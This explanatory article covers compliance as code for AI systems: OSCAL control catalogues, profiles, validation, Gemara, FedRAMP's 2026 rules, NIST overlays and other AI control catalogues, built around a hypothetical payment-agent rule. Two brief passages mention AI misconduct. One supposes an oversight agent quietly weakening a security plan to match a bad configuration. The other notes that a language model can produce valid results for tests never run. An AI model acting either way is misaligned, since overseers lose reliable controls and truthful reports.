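# Compliance as Code for AI Controls: Control Catalogues, Policy Engines and Cross-Checks against Circuits and Specifications

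## What it means to write compliance as code

Compliance as code means recording an organisation's safeguards, the rules that enforce them and the evidence of whether they work in formats that a computer can read and, where possible, run. The older approach relies on a policy manual, a spreadsheet of obligations and a yearly audit. Compliance as code began in cloud computing, where engineers already described their servers in files that software could execute, and some engineers now apply it to artificial intelligence. For instance, a company may use a program to hold back a new model until it passes its fairness tests, or to let an AI agent act only where a written rule permits the action.

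Auditors call such a safeguard a control, and that is the word's only meaning here. It does not refer to who is in charge of an AI system, or to "AI control", safety researchers' term for methods of getting useful work out of a model that may be acting against its operators.

### A payment rule

A hypothetical example makes the vocabulary easier to follow. A firm lets an AI agent (a language model that can operate other software) pay its bills under one rule. The agent may make a transfer only if the recipient is approved and either the amount is at most 10,000 euros or a human approval is on record. The system refuses everything else.

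The rule has three inputs: `amount`, in whole euros; `recipient_approved`, which is true or false; and `human_approval`, also true or false. Written as a formula, it is

permit = recipient_approved AND (amount ≤ 10,000 OR human_approval)

The amount matters only through its comparison with 10,000, so eight rows cover every case.

| Recipient approved | Amount at most 10,000 euros | Human approval on record | Decision |
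|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | permit |
| yes | yes | no | permit |
| yes | no | yes | permit |
| yes | no | no | refuse |
| no | yes | yes | refuse |
| no | yes | no | refuse |
| no | no | yes | refuse |
| no | no | no | refuse |

A transfer of exactly 10,000 euros to an approved recipient goes through without human approval, but a transfer of 10,001 euros needs it. Human approval does not permit a transfer to an unapproved recipient. A hasty reader of the English sentence could easily mistake human approval for a general override and so permit two of the five transfers that the table refuses.

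### Requirement, control, rule, test and evidence

Much of the vocabulary comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards body. NIST's catalogue *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, which is mandatory for US federal information systems, defines a requirement as an obligation imposed by law or policy or, more broadly, any need for protection among people with a stake in the system. For the payment agent, a requirement might be that the firm must not lose large sums to mistaken or fraudulent transfers. The requirement doesn't specify how the firm should prevent such losses.

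A control is a safeguard that the organisation chooses to satisfy the requirement, stated so that someone can check it. Here it might say that automated agents pay only approved recipients and that a human must approve payments above a set limit. The limit is a blank for the organisation to fill in, and many of NIST's controls have such blanks. For example, one control requires the organisation to allocate enough storage for its audit records, but the organisation defines how long it must keep them. Once filled in, the value is part of the control, and assessors judge the completed statement. Two firms can therefore cite the same control identifier and have quite different protection, one with a limit of 2,000 euros and the other with 10,000. NIST warns that when one system relies on a control that another team runs, a matching identifier does not guarantee that the safeguard suits the risk.

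The rule is the exact condition that a machine can evaluate, in this case the formula above. It is narrower than the control, which also needs people to decide who may add a recipient to the approved list and to train the staff who give approvals. The payment rule is also an unusually easy example, because its requirement consists of a number and two yes-or-no facts. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies of how engineers put responsible-AI principles into practice and describes a "policy-to-code gap". Principles such as fairness or transparency do not tell a developer what to build, which metric to watch or what should trigger an intervention. People interpret them by hand, and their interpretations differ.

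NIST's glossary entry *Test* defines a test as exercising an object under specified conditions to compare its actual behaviour with its expected behaviour. For example, a tester might submit a transfer of 10,001 euros to an approved recipient without human approval and expect a refusal. A test runs on a few requests chosen because the right answer is already known, whereas the rule runs on every real request, without anyone having worked out the answer beforehand. A firm with a correct rule but no tests has little reason to believe that the rule is correct or still switched on.

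Evidence is a record, tied to a control, that shows what check a person or tool ran, on what, when and with what result. A test that passes but leaves no record produces no evidence, and this happens often in machine learning. Nirujan and colleagues cite a study by Foalem and others of 85 open-source projects, all of which used software libraries for fairness, privacy or explanation. The developers mostly logged training metrics and system performance, and rarely kept the fairness measures or privacy settings an auditor would want.

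The whole chain resembles the one from obligation to control to executable check to evidence that Nweke and Yeng proposed in 2026 and Nirujan and colleagues also describe. Splitting the check into a rule and a test is useful because the rule stops a bad payment, and the firm uses the test to find out whether the rule would still stop one.

Evidence can also be genuine but insufficient. For NIST, assessing a control means finding out how far the organisation has implemented it correctly, whether it operates as intended and whether it produces the desired outcome. If the firm's approver clicks "yes" on everything, the firm can still lose money even though the rule is in place, it refuses what it should and the log is complete.

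### What a yearly audit can miss

An audit of documents compares a description of a system with a standard on a particular date. If the system changes every week, a yearly audit covers about one version in fifty-two. For example, an auditor might read the payment policy in January and find a limit of 10,000 euros. In March a developer raises the limit in the software to 50,000 to clear a backlog, and in November someone changes it back. By the next January the policy and the software agree again, after eight months in which they did not. An auditor who read only the policy could not have caught this, though one who sampled actual payments might have.

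Machine learning makes the problem worse, since a system's behaviour can change when nobody has edited anything. A model's performance depends on the data it receives. Nirujan and colleagues point out that performance can decline without any obvious failure, while processor and memory readings stay normal. They conclude that a check before deployment is not enough to establish trust in such a system. They also describe "code–document drift", in which descriptions that people write by hand after development go out of date as the data, code and model configuration change.

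The standard also changes. NIST published the current revision of its catalogue in September 2020, and on 27 August 2025 it issued a minor release that added one control and two enhancements to existing controls, and made a number of revisions. A firm that had matched its safeguards to the old text would have to check them against the new text.

Frequent automated checks help with all of this, but only for what they test. A weekly check with the wrong limit gives false reassurance fifty-two times a year, compared with once for an annual audit. NIST's controls also have administrative and physical aspects, many of which a person still has to inspect.

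### From servers to AI systems

People who run servers faced the problem first. With "infrastructure as code", engineers describe servers, networks and storage in files, and a tool builds them from the files. *Understanding Everything as Code* (Wei, Madhavji and Steinbacher, 2025) examined 128 academic and trade documents on practices of this kind and found infrastructure as code in 91, far more than any other practice. Once a file describes the planned server, a program can check the plan against a rule before the server is built.

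Policy as code puts that comparison into practice. *An Empirical Study of Policy-as-Code Adoption in Open-Source Software Projects* (Foalem, Khomh and colleagues, 2026) describes how people previously enforced policies by hand or embedded them in applications, where they were hard to change or audit. Policy as code moves the rules into separate files. A program called a policy engine checks a request against these rules and returns a decision such as allow, warn or deny. The paper gives the example of a firm that wants every rented server to carry a label for auditing and cost tracking. The engine reads the deployment plan and lists each server that lacks the label, so the firm can fix the plan before the servers exist.

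Government security assessment was moving in a similar direction. NIST (2017) described a method for automated assessments that compare the desired state with the actual state and report defects. NIST's later revision of the method refers to testable controls and automatable tests for continuous monitoring.

Compliance as code came late to AI. In *A Technical Policy Blueprint for Trustworthy Decentralized AI* (2025), Kassem, Banks and colleagues proposed policy as code for shared datasets and models. Under one of their example policies, nobody may download a dataset until its designated owners have signed. In *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (2026), Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues observe that the European Union's AI Act and the main voluntary frameworks set out what an organisation must assure but offer no executable format for doing it. They built a system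 with separate layers for policy, evidence and enforcement, which produces its evidence as a by-product of training a model. They tried it on a credit-scoring model and a medical-imaging model.

Compliance as code appears to be little used for AI so far. Foalem and colleagues classified 399 public code repositories that used at least one of nine policy tools. Documentation projects made up 37 per cent and tooling 32 per cent, while projects for running machine-learning systems made up 1 per cent and AI research projects 0.2 per cent, or a single repository. The sample covers public projects with a last commit in 2024, so it leaves out private company use and anything newer. The research literature is more recent but has a similar gap, since many of the studies that Nirujan and colleagues reviewed propose an architecture or a prototype, and fewer follow one through long use in production.

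### Document, executable rule and proof

There is no agreed definition of compliance as code. Wei and colleagues found that some researchers use the term for writing controls in OSCAL, NIST's data formats for controls and their assessment. Some practitioners treat it as the part of policy as code that deals with regulations, and others extend it to the whole cycle from implementation to reporting. The name matters less than what a given artefact can establish, which differs greatly between a machine-readable document, an executable rule and proof that somebody followed the rule.

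A machine-readable document records what an organisation claims. Software can search it, compare it with last month's version and list every control that has no owner. The format does not show whether the claims are true, so a flawless file may describe a limit of 10,000 euros that no payment software applies.

An executable rule can stop the forbidden transfer only if every transfer passes through the policy engine, the payment software obeys the engine's decision, and the inputs are true. If the engine receives `human_approval` as true, it uses that value even if no human approved anything. *Ontological Knowledge Blocks* (2026) describes a related limitation of engines such as Open Policy Agent (OPA), which is open source and widely used. These engines work on the state of a system, and the data they are built to handle doesn't include claims about where an AI decision came from. In the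 design by Kassem and colleagues, the engine verifies signatures and other evidence before it issues an approval, and a separate gatekeeper releases the data only once it has that approval. This is an improvement, although it moves some of the trust to whoever holds the signing keys.

A proof that somebody followed the rule is meant for outsiders, such as a regulator or a bank that does not want to take the firm's word. The version with the strongest guarantee is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that a statement holds without revealing anything else about the private values behind it. The firm could show that a payment satisfied the rule without disclosing the amount or the recipient. The proof establishes that the values fed into it satisfy the formula. It does not by itself show that those values match a real payment, and it does not cover payments made outside the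 system without a proof.

### One rule, several versions

A firm that wanted all of this for its payment agent would write the same rule several times. The rule begins as a catalogue entry, with an identifier and the 10,000-euro limit as a parameter. A programmer turns it into a policy in Rego, OPA's rule language, and a tester writes sample requests with their expected decisions. For zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographer needs the rule as an arithmetic circuit, a set of equations over a finite field (a number system with finitely many elements) that hold exactly when the payment complies. Someone else writes a formal specification, a mathematically exact statement that can be used to prove, for example, that no unapproved recipient is ever paid. Each translation is usually done by a different person, in a language that handles numbers and missing values in its own way. If the programmer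 writes "less than" instead of "at most", the policy and the circuit disagree only on payments of exactly 10,000 euros to approved recipients without human approval. If a request lacks the approval field, the policy may treat it as a "no", while the circuit needs a number there, which someone has to choose. The policy, the circuit and the specification form three pairs that can disagree, and a fourth version would raise that to six. A cross-target check, which runs the same inputs through each version, can expose mistakes that nobody would have reason to notice in a single version. It cannot expose a mistake that all the translators share, such as reading human approval as a general override.

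## How OSCAL represents a control

The payment rule begins as a catalogue entry, and the other versions use its identifier and limit. The entry is written in OSCAL, the Open Security Controls Assessment Language, which NIST developed with FedRAMP, the US government programme that certifies cloud services for federal agencies. FedRAMP says work on OSCAL began in 2016. The OSCAL Foundation, an industry consortium that promotes the format, gives a different date. The timeline in its *Machine-Readable FedRAMP Artifacts* (2026) puts the start in 2018 and the release of version 1.0.0 in 2021.

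OSCAL consists of models, each of which defines the fields in one kind of document, which fields are compulsory and what each may contain. An author can write the document in XML, JSON or YAML, three common text formats for structured data. *Charting the Course for NIST OSCAL* (Iorga and Nguyen, 2025) explains that software can convert one format into another without losing anything.

OSCAL has eight models. Seven cover the stages from publishing a control to repairing a failure: catalogue, profile, component definition, system security plan, assessment plan, assessment results, and plan of action and milestones. The eighth, control mapping, relates the controls in one framework to those in another, with labels such as "equivalent-to" or "subset-of". NIST's *Layers and Models* lists all eight as released. The newest documentation is NIST's *OSCAL v1.2.3 Reference*. Older counts differ partly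 because the list grew. Iorga and Nguyen listed seven models on 2 December 2025, and ten days later NIST (2025) issued version 1.2.0, which added control mapping. The software library *oscal 0.1.1* also covers seven. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues count six because they leave out both control mapping and the system security plan.

### The catalogue entry

Here is the payment rule as a hypothetical control in YAML. A complete catalogue file would also need a title, a version and a few other administrative fields.

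```yaml
id: pay-1
title: Limits on payments by automated agents
params:
  - id: pay-1_limit
    label: largest amount in euros payable without human approval
props:
  - name: test-file
    ns: urn:example:payments
    value: tests/pay-1-limit.rego
links:
  - href: payment-policy.pdf
    rel: reference
parts:
  - id: pay-1_smt
    name: statement
    prose: >-
      An automated agent may make a transfer only if the recipient
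      is approved and either the amount is at most
      {{ insert: param, pay-1_limit }} euros or a human approval
      is on record. The system refuses everything else.
```

Every later document refers to the control by its identifier, `pay-1`. The statement is the text that people must satisfy. The parameter, under `params`, is the blank for the limit, and the expression in double braces shows where its value goes in the sentence. Properties (`props`) are short labelled facts for software. This one gives the location of a test, and its `ns` field shows that the firm defined the label itself. Links point to related documents, in this case the payment policy.

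The statement is still an English sentence, so someone has to turn it into an executable rule separately.

### Profiles and how software resolves them

A catalogue offers controls, and a profile selects and adjusts them for a particular use. Every control that appears in the later documents must come through a profile. The firm's profile could contain this:

```yaml
imports:
  - href: payments-catalog.yaml
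    include-controls:
      - with-ids:
          - pay-1
modify:
  set-parameters:
    - param-id: pay-1_limit
      values:
        - "10000"
```

To use the profile, software first resolves it, which means working out the single list of controls it describes. The software opens the catalogue and keeps only the controls that the profile selects. If the profile draws on several sources, the software combines the selections and deals with duplicates. Then it applies the profile's changes, which here means setting `pay-1_limit` to 10000. The result is an ordinary catalogue with one control. The braces stay in the statement, and a program that displays the control fills in the number.

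A profile can also import another profile. A cautious subsidiary could import the firm's profile and lower the limit to 2,000 euros, and its software would resolve the firm's profile first. NIST's planned overlays for AI systems are likewise adjusted selections of controls. Profiles can add, change or remove parts of a control, so a profile can weaken a control as easily as strengthen it. OSCAL makes the change traceable to the original text, but someone still has to check it.

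Who sets a control's parameters also affects how much protection it gives. FedRAMP used to assign many parameter values and found that hardly any provider tried to exceed them. If the assigned value called for an action every 30 days, providers aimed for 30 days, even where their service might do it daily. FedRAMP's 2026 rules withdrew most of these values and require providers to record what they actually do.

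### From component to corrective action

Suppose the firm buys its payment gateway from a vendor. The gateway is a component, NIST's term for anything that can satisfy a control, such as software, hardware, a service, a policy or a process. The vendor writes a component definition stating that the gateway can refuse transfers above a configurable amount. The firm's software copies this into the system security plan, which describes how the system meets its controls. The firm then adds that the gateway's limit is 10,000 euros, that the finance department keeps the list of approved recipients and that two managers give approvals. The plan also has a field for how far each control is in place. Copying saves work, but the vendor's statement about what the gateway *can* do may end up in the plan of a firm that never switched the limit on.

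The assessment plan sets out what assessors will check, how and when. For `pay-1`, one task might be to attempt the test transfer of 10,001 euros without human approval. The plan describes this test but does not run it. NIST intends to expand the assessment models in OSCAL 2.0 to support automated assessment.

Now suppose a developer has raised the gateway's limit to 50,000 euros, and the test transfer goes through. The assessment results record the date, the assessor's observations, the supporting evidence and a finding that the system does not satisfy the control. They can also describe the resulting risk. The plan of action and milestones then tracks the repair. According to the chart in *Continuous Proactive Security with OSCAL* (Iorga, 2025), each item in the plan includes an identifier, the affected controls and details of the weakness. The firm might add a deadline for restoring the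 limit.

Iorga, in *The Anatomy of OSCAL Models*, shows how the documents connect. The assessment results import the assessment plan, which imports the system security plan, which imports the profile, which imports the catalogue. An auditor can therefore trace the failed transfer back to the catalogue sentence it violated. Doing the same in a folder of Word files would take an afternoon of searching and depend on everyone having used consistent names.

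### What schema validation proves

A schema is a machine-readable description of a model, and a validator is a program that checks a file against the schema. A file is well formed if software can read it as JSON, XML or YAML. It is valid if it also has the required fields, with the right kind of content in each. NIST requires OSCAL tools to check both.

Some checks cover more than the format of individual fields. NIST's *Control Mapping Model v1.2.3 XML Format Index*, for example, requires any role that an action refers to be listed in the same document. Such checks catch real mistakes. The version 1.1.0 changes on NIST's *Releases* page include a fix for a "missing key violation" found when validating NIST's own security catalogue.

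The entry for `pay-1` contains a mistake that validation would not catch. Its property points to `tests/pay-1-limit.rego`, which does not exist in this example. The schema requires a property to have a text name and a text value, and this one has both. NIST's *Complete v1.0.1 XML Metaschema Reference* says that the names of assessment activity properties "may be locally defined", and an organisation can also define its own names in a control entry by using its own namespace. A validator would not normally be set up to treat `test-file` as a file reference or open the file. The entry should therefore pass, and a reader could easily assume that someone had run the named test.

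A misspelt property name is just as hard to notice. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues, who propose 16 new properties for AI controls, rely on software ignoring any property it does not recognise, which keeps older tools working. But if someone types `test-flie`, a program looking for `test-file` will find nothing and may skip the test without reporting an error.

The parameter shows that an OSCAL file can be valid even if the control it describes is inadequate. OSCAL stores parameter values as text, so the validator would accept "10000000" as the limit, or a phrase with no number in it. It would reject the correct limit, 10000, if the firm left out the quotation marks, because YAML software would read the value as a number.

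Validation also cannot show that a control is implemented or that a result is true. If an assessor recorded a pass for a test that never took place, the file would still validate as long as the date was in the right format.

A published example shows why the last point matters. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues checked their assessment results against NIST's schema for version 1.2.1, so other OSCAL software should be able to read them. For their credit-scoring model they report a gender ratio of 0.818, which passes a threshold of 0.80. But the underlying rates they give, 35.16 per cent for women and 27.68 per cent for men, have a ratio of 0.787, which would fail. The figures may come from different versions of the data. Either ratio would be valid under the schema, whether it was marked as a pass or a fail.

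### Gemara

Gemara, a competing schema from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), places the test closer to the control than OSCAL does. According to OpenSSF's *ControlCatalog*, each control must have an objective, which states its purpose, and a list of assessment requirements. Each requirement is a narrow condition that an evaluator can verify, usually a sentence with "MUST" in it, and must specify the situations where it applies. OpenSSF still labels the format experimental.

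In Gemara the objective of the payment control might be to prevent large losses from mistaken or fraudulent transfers. Its assessment requirements could be:

- The system MUST refuse any transfer to an unapproved recipient.
- The system MUST refuse any transfer above 10,000 euros that has no human approval on record.
- The system MUST permit a transfer of 10,000 euros to an approved recipient without human approval.

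The third requirement is needed because a gateway that refused everything would meet the other two. Writing the list forces the author to think about such cases early. Objectives and assessment methods are optional in an OSCAL control, but a Gemara control is invalid without the assessment-requirements field.

OSCAL is better suited to reuse. Gemara's control has no parameter field, so the limit of 10,000 is written into the text of two requirements, and a firm with a different limit has to rewrite both. OSCAL also has profiles for adjusting other people's controls and a chain of documents that ends in a repair plan. A team writing its own controls for engineers to test may find Gemara easier, while one that has to adapt NIST's catalogue and report to assessors gains more from OSCAL. Neither schema checks that a test exists, so even a Gemara requirement may be a sentence its author never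 tried to verify.

### What FedRAMP now requires

In a request for comments at the start of 2026, FedRAMP reported that it had processed more than 100 authorisations in 2025 under Rev5, its established route, which uses NIST's control catalogue. None of the submissions used OSCAL. No formal participant in the first pilot of 20x, a newer route built around automated checks, used it either. FedRAMP's documents therefore contradict Cilla Ugarte and colleagues, who write that FedRAMP mandates OSCAL for all cloud service authorisations.

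FedRAMP proposed to require machine-readable packages under Rev5 from 30 September 2026, with OSCAL as one accepted format. Most commenters were deeply concerned about the complexity of the change, and nearly all wanted more time. FedRAMP's *Initial Outcome from RFC-0024 Rev5 Machine-Readable Packages* (2026), published in March, therefore postponed the dates and required comprehensive machine-readable data only for the highest class of certification.

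The final rules took effect on 4 July 2026. FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* describes a move from Word and Excel templates to "simplified JSON documents or (in some cases) optional OSCAL". Where a rule has a JSON schema, FedRAMP (2026) requires documents to be valid against it unless otherwise stated in the rule. These schemas are FedRAMP's own. One covers the Security Decision Record, which, together with a package overview, replaces the system security plan. FedRAMP's *Security Decision Record* (2026) requires providers to supply this record both as JSON and in human-readable form. FedRAMP also replaced plans of action and milestones with a list of accepted weaknesses, because providers mostly used the plans to accept weaknesses for long periods. Two of the seven documents in OSCAL's chain therefore no longer have direct counterparts in FedRAMP, which helped to create the format.

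FedRAMP's *Rev5 Deadlines* sets these dates for the rules that matter most here:

| Rev5 rules | New applicants | Existing certificate holders | End of grace period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification, including the JSON requirement | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | First independent assessment started after 1 January 2027 |
| Certification package overview | 1 January 2027 | 1 July 2027 | First independent assessment started after 1 July 2027 |
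| Security Decision Record | 1 January 2027 | 1 August 2027 | First independent assessment started after 1 August 2027 |

FedRAMP will stop accepting new Rev5 certifications on 11 June 2027, so new applicants have only a few months to use that route under these rules. Existing certifications stay active until at least the end of 2028.

The FedRAMP 20x certification rules have applied to new applicants since 4 July 2026, and they cover checking and accuracy as well as format. Providers in the second-highest class must have at least two automated methods of checking each of FedRAMP's security indicators, and those in the highest class at least four. Providers also remain responsible for the accuracy of everything in the package, including anything a contractor or tool wrote for them.

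In a May 2026 preview of the rules, FedRAMP's *Agency Use* (2026) still told federal agencies that their compliance software must be able to produce and read both OSCAL and JSON. FedRAMP has named the OSCAL Foundation as a partner, but FedRAMP will not build tools for providers itself, which it estimates would cost three to five times its budget or more. Its rules give a company writing controls for an AI agent little reason to choose OSCAL, though the company might still do so for NIST's ready-made catalogues or for the traceability.

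### NIST's plans for the format

NIST CSWP 53, by Iorga and Nguyen, is much more optimistic. NIST published it as an initial public draft in December 2025 and took comments until 13 January 2026. Iorga and Nguyen compare OSCAL to the standard shipping container, which removed the need to handle every cargo differently. They promise faster, cheaper and more accurate audits, and name IBM/Red Hat, Google, Amazon's cloud business and the governments of Australia and Singapore among OSCAL's supporters. They give no measurements of time, cost or accuracy, and OSCAL was absent from FedRAMP's 2025 submissions even though large organisations support it.

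Some of the planned extensions are modest. NIST is working on a model for responsibilities shared by a cloud provider and its customer, and it wants to prepare OSCAL for international standardisation. Iorga and Nguyen also describe linking OSCAL to software bills of materials, which list a program's components, so that a firm could see which controls each component supports.

Their more ambitious proposal is to build a digital twin, a virtual copy of a system, from its OSCAL security plan and let AI agents monitor it. In their example, an agent detects that a configuration change has invalidated some controls. Without human input, it updates the assessment results, writes a plan of action, recommends or makes the repair, revises the security plan and starts a new assessment. For the payment gateway, such an agent might detect the 50,000-euro limit within minutes. It might also resolve the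 mismatch by changing the limit in the plan to 50,000 euros, which would make the plan match the configuration but weaken the control. The firm would need a rule about whether the agent may change the plan or the configuration.

Iorga and Nguyen expect generative AI to write security plans and assessment results too. This conflicts with FedRAMP's request for comments, which encouraged providers to replace written narratives with data taken directly from their systems. FedRAMP excluded the output of generative models from such data because it is not a factual record of a system's state. A language model can take seconds to produce a complete and valid set of assessment results for a test that nobody ran.

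## Control catalogues for AI systems

The firm with the payment agent wrote `pay-1` itself, but it could have started from one of the catalogues of AI controls that several organisations publish. Most of these catalogues give each control a stable identifier, but they vary much more in how exact the controls are. Some of the best-known documents, including the European Union's AI Act, contain hardly anything that a program could check as written.

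### NIST's overlays

NIST chose to adapt its existing security catalogue, SP 800-53, to AI instead of writing a new one. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines an overlay as a fully specified set of controls and guidance made by tailoring a baseline (a standard starting selection of controls). The concept paper, published on 14 August 2025, proposed five use cases. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes them as covering generative AI, predictive AI such as résumé screening or credit underwriting, single agents, groups of agents working together, and the developers of AI systems.

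The payment agent falls under the single-agent case, which NIST planned to cover last. An annotated outline from January (NIST, 2026) lists five planned reports, the first on method and the rest on predictive AI, generative AI, developers and agents, in that order. The report on agents would cover both single-agent and multi-agent systems.

The timetable has slipped. NIST first hoped to issue a public draft early in the 2026 US fiscal year, which began in October 2025. The January outline moved the first two drafts to that year's third quarter, which ended on 30 June 2026. On 20 October 2026, NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed no public draft, and the January outline was the latest text there. NIST planned to finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources, and use of the overlays will be voluntary.

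An executive order of 29 September 2026 instructs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so NIST renamed COSAiS (Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems) as COSIS (Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems). The new name doesn't indicate how capable a system is, since the project still covers models that sort job applications. NIST didn't change its earlier documents, so anyone looking for the overlays has to search for both names.

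NIST is also preparing a separate document, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, which applies its general Cybersecurity Framework to AI and has been published as a preliminary draft (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025). Despite its title, it is not an OSCAL profile.

### What an overlay changes

The outline covers 11 sample controls for predictive AI, including RA-05, which requires an organisation to monitor and scan its systems for vulnerabilities.

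| Part of RA-05 | In SP 800-53 | In the outline |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Monitor and scan for vulnerabilities | No change |
| Frequency | A blank for the organisation to fill in | At deployment, after significant changes to the model or its pipeline, and at intervals the organisation sets from its risk assessment |
| Discussion | General advice | Adds advice on machine-learning frameworks, specialised libraries and model files |

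A program could check whether a scan ran at deployment, but it could check for a scan after each significant change only if someone had decided which changes are significant. Retraining on a new month of data might or might not count. The last part of the frequency still leaves the interval for the organisation to choose.

The outline suggests a parameter value for only one of the 11 controls, RA-05. For the other 10, it changes only the discussion, which is guidance. For AC-06, on least privilege, NIST advises organisations to "consider" giving training pipelines and monitoring agents their own separate identities, so a firm that considers this and decides against it has still followed the advice.

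The overlay may therefore contribute more through the controls it selects than through new wording. NIST assumes the organisation has already implemented the baseline for moderate-impact systems, and six of the 11 samples are not in that baseline. The outline names 48 further candidates without developing them. They include access enforcement (AC-03), the closest to the payment rule, and formal correspondence (SA-17(03)), which concerns showing that a system matches a formal specification. NIST intends to publish the finished overlays in several data formats, but the outline doesn't mention OSCAL.

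### The AI Controls Matrix

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body, already has a complete catalogue of AI controls. *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) has 247 controls in 18 domains, four more controls than the first release in 2025. The matrix extends the Alliance's older catalogue for cloud services and adds a domain of 13 controls for model security.

The control most relevant to the payment agent is AIS-11, which reads in full, "Establish security boundaries for agents." A program could not check this because it specifies neither a boundary nor an action the agent must be unable to take. The 10,000-euro rule would satisfy it, but a paragraph in a staff handbook arguably would too. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) adds steps for an auditor, such as checking whether the model can plan actions or call other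 software and inspecting its refusals and output filters. These steps make the control easier to audit, but a person still has to judge the answers.

Other controls in the same catalogue are much more exact. MDS-08 requires organisations to calculate checksums of saved models and compare them, at least annually or after the model changes hands. A checksum is a short fingerprint of a file, and if the cryptographic method is sound, any change to the file will in practice change the checksum. A program can do the whole comparison, though someone has to tell it when the model changed hands. MDS-09 requires a signature check every time a model is loaded from storage, and software could enforce this by blocking any model without a valid signature.

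A precisely worded control can also mislead. LOG-15 requires the organisation to log all inputs to a model, including their content. Under its audit steps, however, the auditor checks that the log does not capture sensitive research data unless there is an explicit need for it. A program that compared each input with its log entry word for word would fail a firm that had redacted a trade secret, while an auditor following those steps would probably pass it.

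The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICM Machine Readable Bundle (JSON/YAML/OSCAL)* (2026), released on 4 August, contains the controls, assessment questionnaire and implementation guidelines in OSCAL as well as plain JSON and YAML. The mappings to other frameworks come only in JSON and YAML, although OSCAL now has a model for such mappings. The bundle's description does not mention the auditing guidelines, which contain most of the detail on how to check a control.

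### The CoSAI risk map

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project of the standards consortium OASIS Open, publishes a smaller catalogue as part of a risk map. The material came from Google, according to CoSAI's *Google Donates Secure AI Framework (SAIF) Data to Coalition for Secure AI* (2025). The map links the components of an AI system to risks and to the controls that reduce them, and distinguishes organisations that create models from those that use them. CoSAI's *secure ai tooling* provides the map as YAML files with JSON schemas, so software can read it and validate changes.

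In Google's framework, set out in *Controls*, the Agent User Control begins "Ensure user approval for any actions performed by agents/plugins" and applies to actions that alter a user's data or are taken on the user's behalf. This is far more definite than AIS-11, because a program could check the log for an approval next to every action.

But the payment rule would fail that check. A transfer of 500 euros to an approved supplier is an action on the firm's behalf, and the rule permits it without human approval. The firm might answer that its managers approved all such payments in advance when they set the limit. Google's sentence doesn't specify whether standing permission counts, so a programmer writing the check would have to decide. The control is also looser than the payment rule in one respect, because it would accept a transfer to an unapproved recipient if the user had agreed to it.

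Smaller or more specialised catalogues also mix testable controls with vague ones. RAND's control II.ACA-1 restricts a model's interface to authorised users, which a tester could check by trying an unauthorised account. *Least Privilege for Plugins*, from FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, limits what external tools can do if someone manipulates the agent that calls them. OWASP, a software-security community, is vaguer in its *General controls*, where it asks an organisation to make sure that all its AI initiatives are known and under control. No program can confirm that as worded, because the initiatives that matter most are those missing from the organisation's inventory.

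### What the AI Act supplies

Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act set the main legal requirements for high-risk systems, and applying each one requires judgement.

| Article | What the system or its provider must have | What remains to be decided |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | A risk management process throughout the system's life | How much remaining risk is acceptable |
| 10 | Relevant and sufficiently representative data for training and testing | Representative of whom, and by what measure |
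| 11 | Technical documentation before the system goes on the market | How much detail is enough |
| 12 | Automatic logging of events | Which events, for most systems |
| 13 | Instructions that let users interpret the output and use it properly | How clear they must be |
| 14 | A design that lets people oversee the system effectively | What effective oversight is |
| 15 | Appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | The appropriate level of each |

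Article 14 contains one rule that could almost be coded as written. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match from a remote biometric identification system until at least two people have separately confirmed it. Software could require two confirmations from different accounts, but it could not easily check whether both people had the competence that the Act also demands, or whether the second had copied the first.

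According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amending law known as the Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Papers that give August 2026 as the deadline are out of date. The credit-scoring model that Cilla Ugarte and colleagues tested would face the first deadline, and their medical-imaging model probably the second. An agent that only pays a firm's bills would probably not count as high-risk.

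Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, are supposed to fill in the missing detail. Once the EU has published a standard's reference in its Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. The work ran late, which was one of the Commission's reasons for proposing the delay. In October 2025 the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC released a draft on quality management, prEN 18286, for public comment, and they were then aiming to have the main standards ready in the last quarter of 2026. The draft gives providers no presumption, and because it serves Article 17, it would not settle what level of accuracy Article 15 requires.

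The Act's articles could be published as an OSCAL catalogue. The claim that nobody had done so before 2026 is unproven, since a single file dated earlier in a public code repository would refute it. The Cloud Security Alliance's bundle does not refute it, because the bundle came out in August 2026 and its OSCAL files contain the Alliance's own controls rather than the Act's articles. An OSCAL version would make the articles easier to cite and track, but it would not resolve any entry in the right-hand column of the table.

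### ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST AI RMF

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, describes a management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and regular reviews through which an organisation runs its work on AI. Outside auditors can certify an organisation against it. The standard also has an annex of controls, but they mostly require the organisation to define a process and follow it. For the payment agent, a certificate would suggest that the firm sets and reviews limits in an orderly way, but it would not show whether the limit is 10,000 euros or 10 million.

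NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), also from 2023, is voluntary. It sets out desirable outcomes under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. One outcome is that the organisation regularly evaluates its system for safety risks and keeps the remaining risk within its own tolerance. NIST presents the framework as a way to bring trustworthiness into the design, use and evaluation of AI, and suggests using it alongside the SP 800-53 overlays.

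This generality is reasonable. A law shouldn't set the same accuracy threshold for cancer screening and exam grading, and a management standard has to suit both banks and hospitals. But somebody has to choose the measure and the threshold before a compliance tool can find violations.

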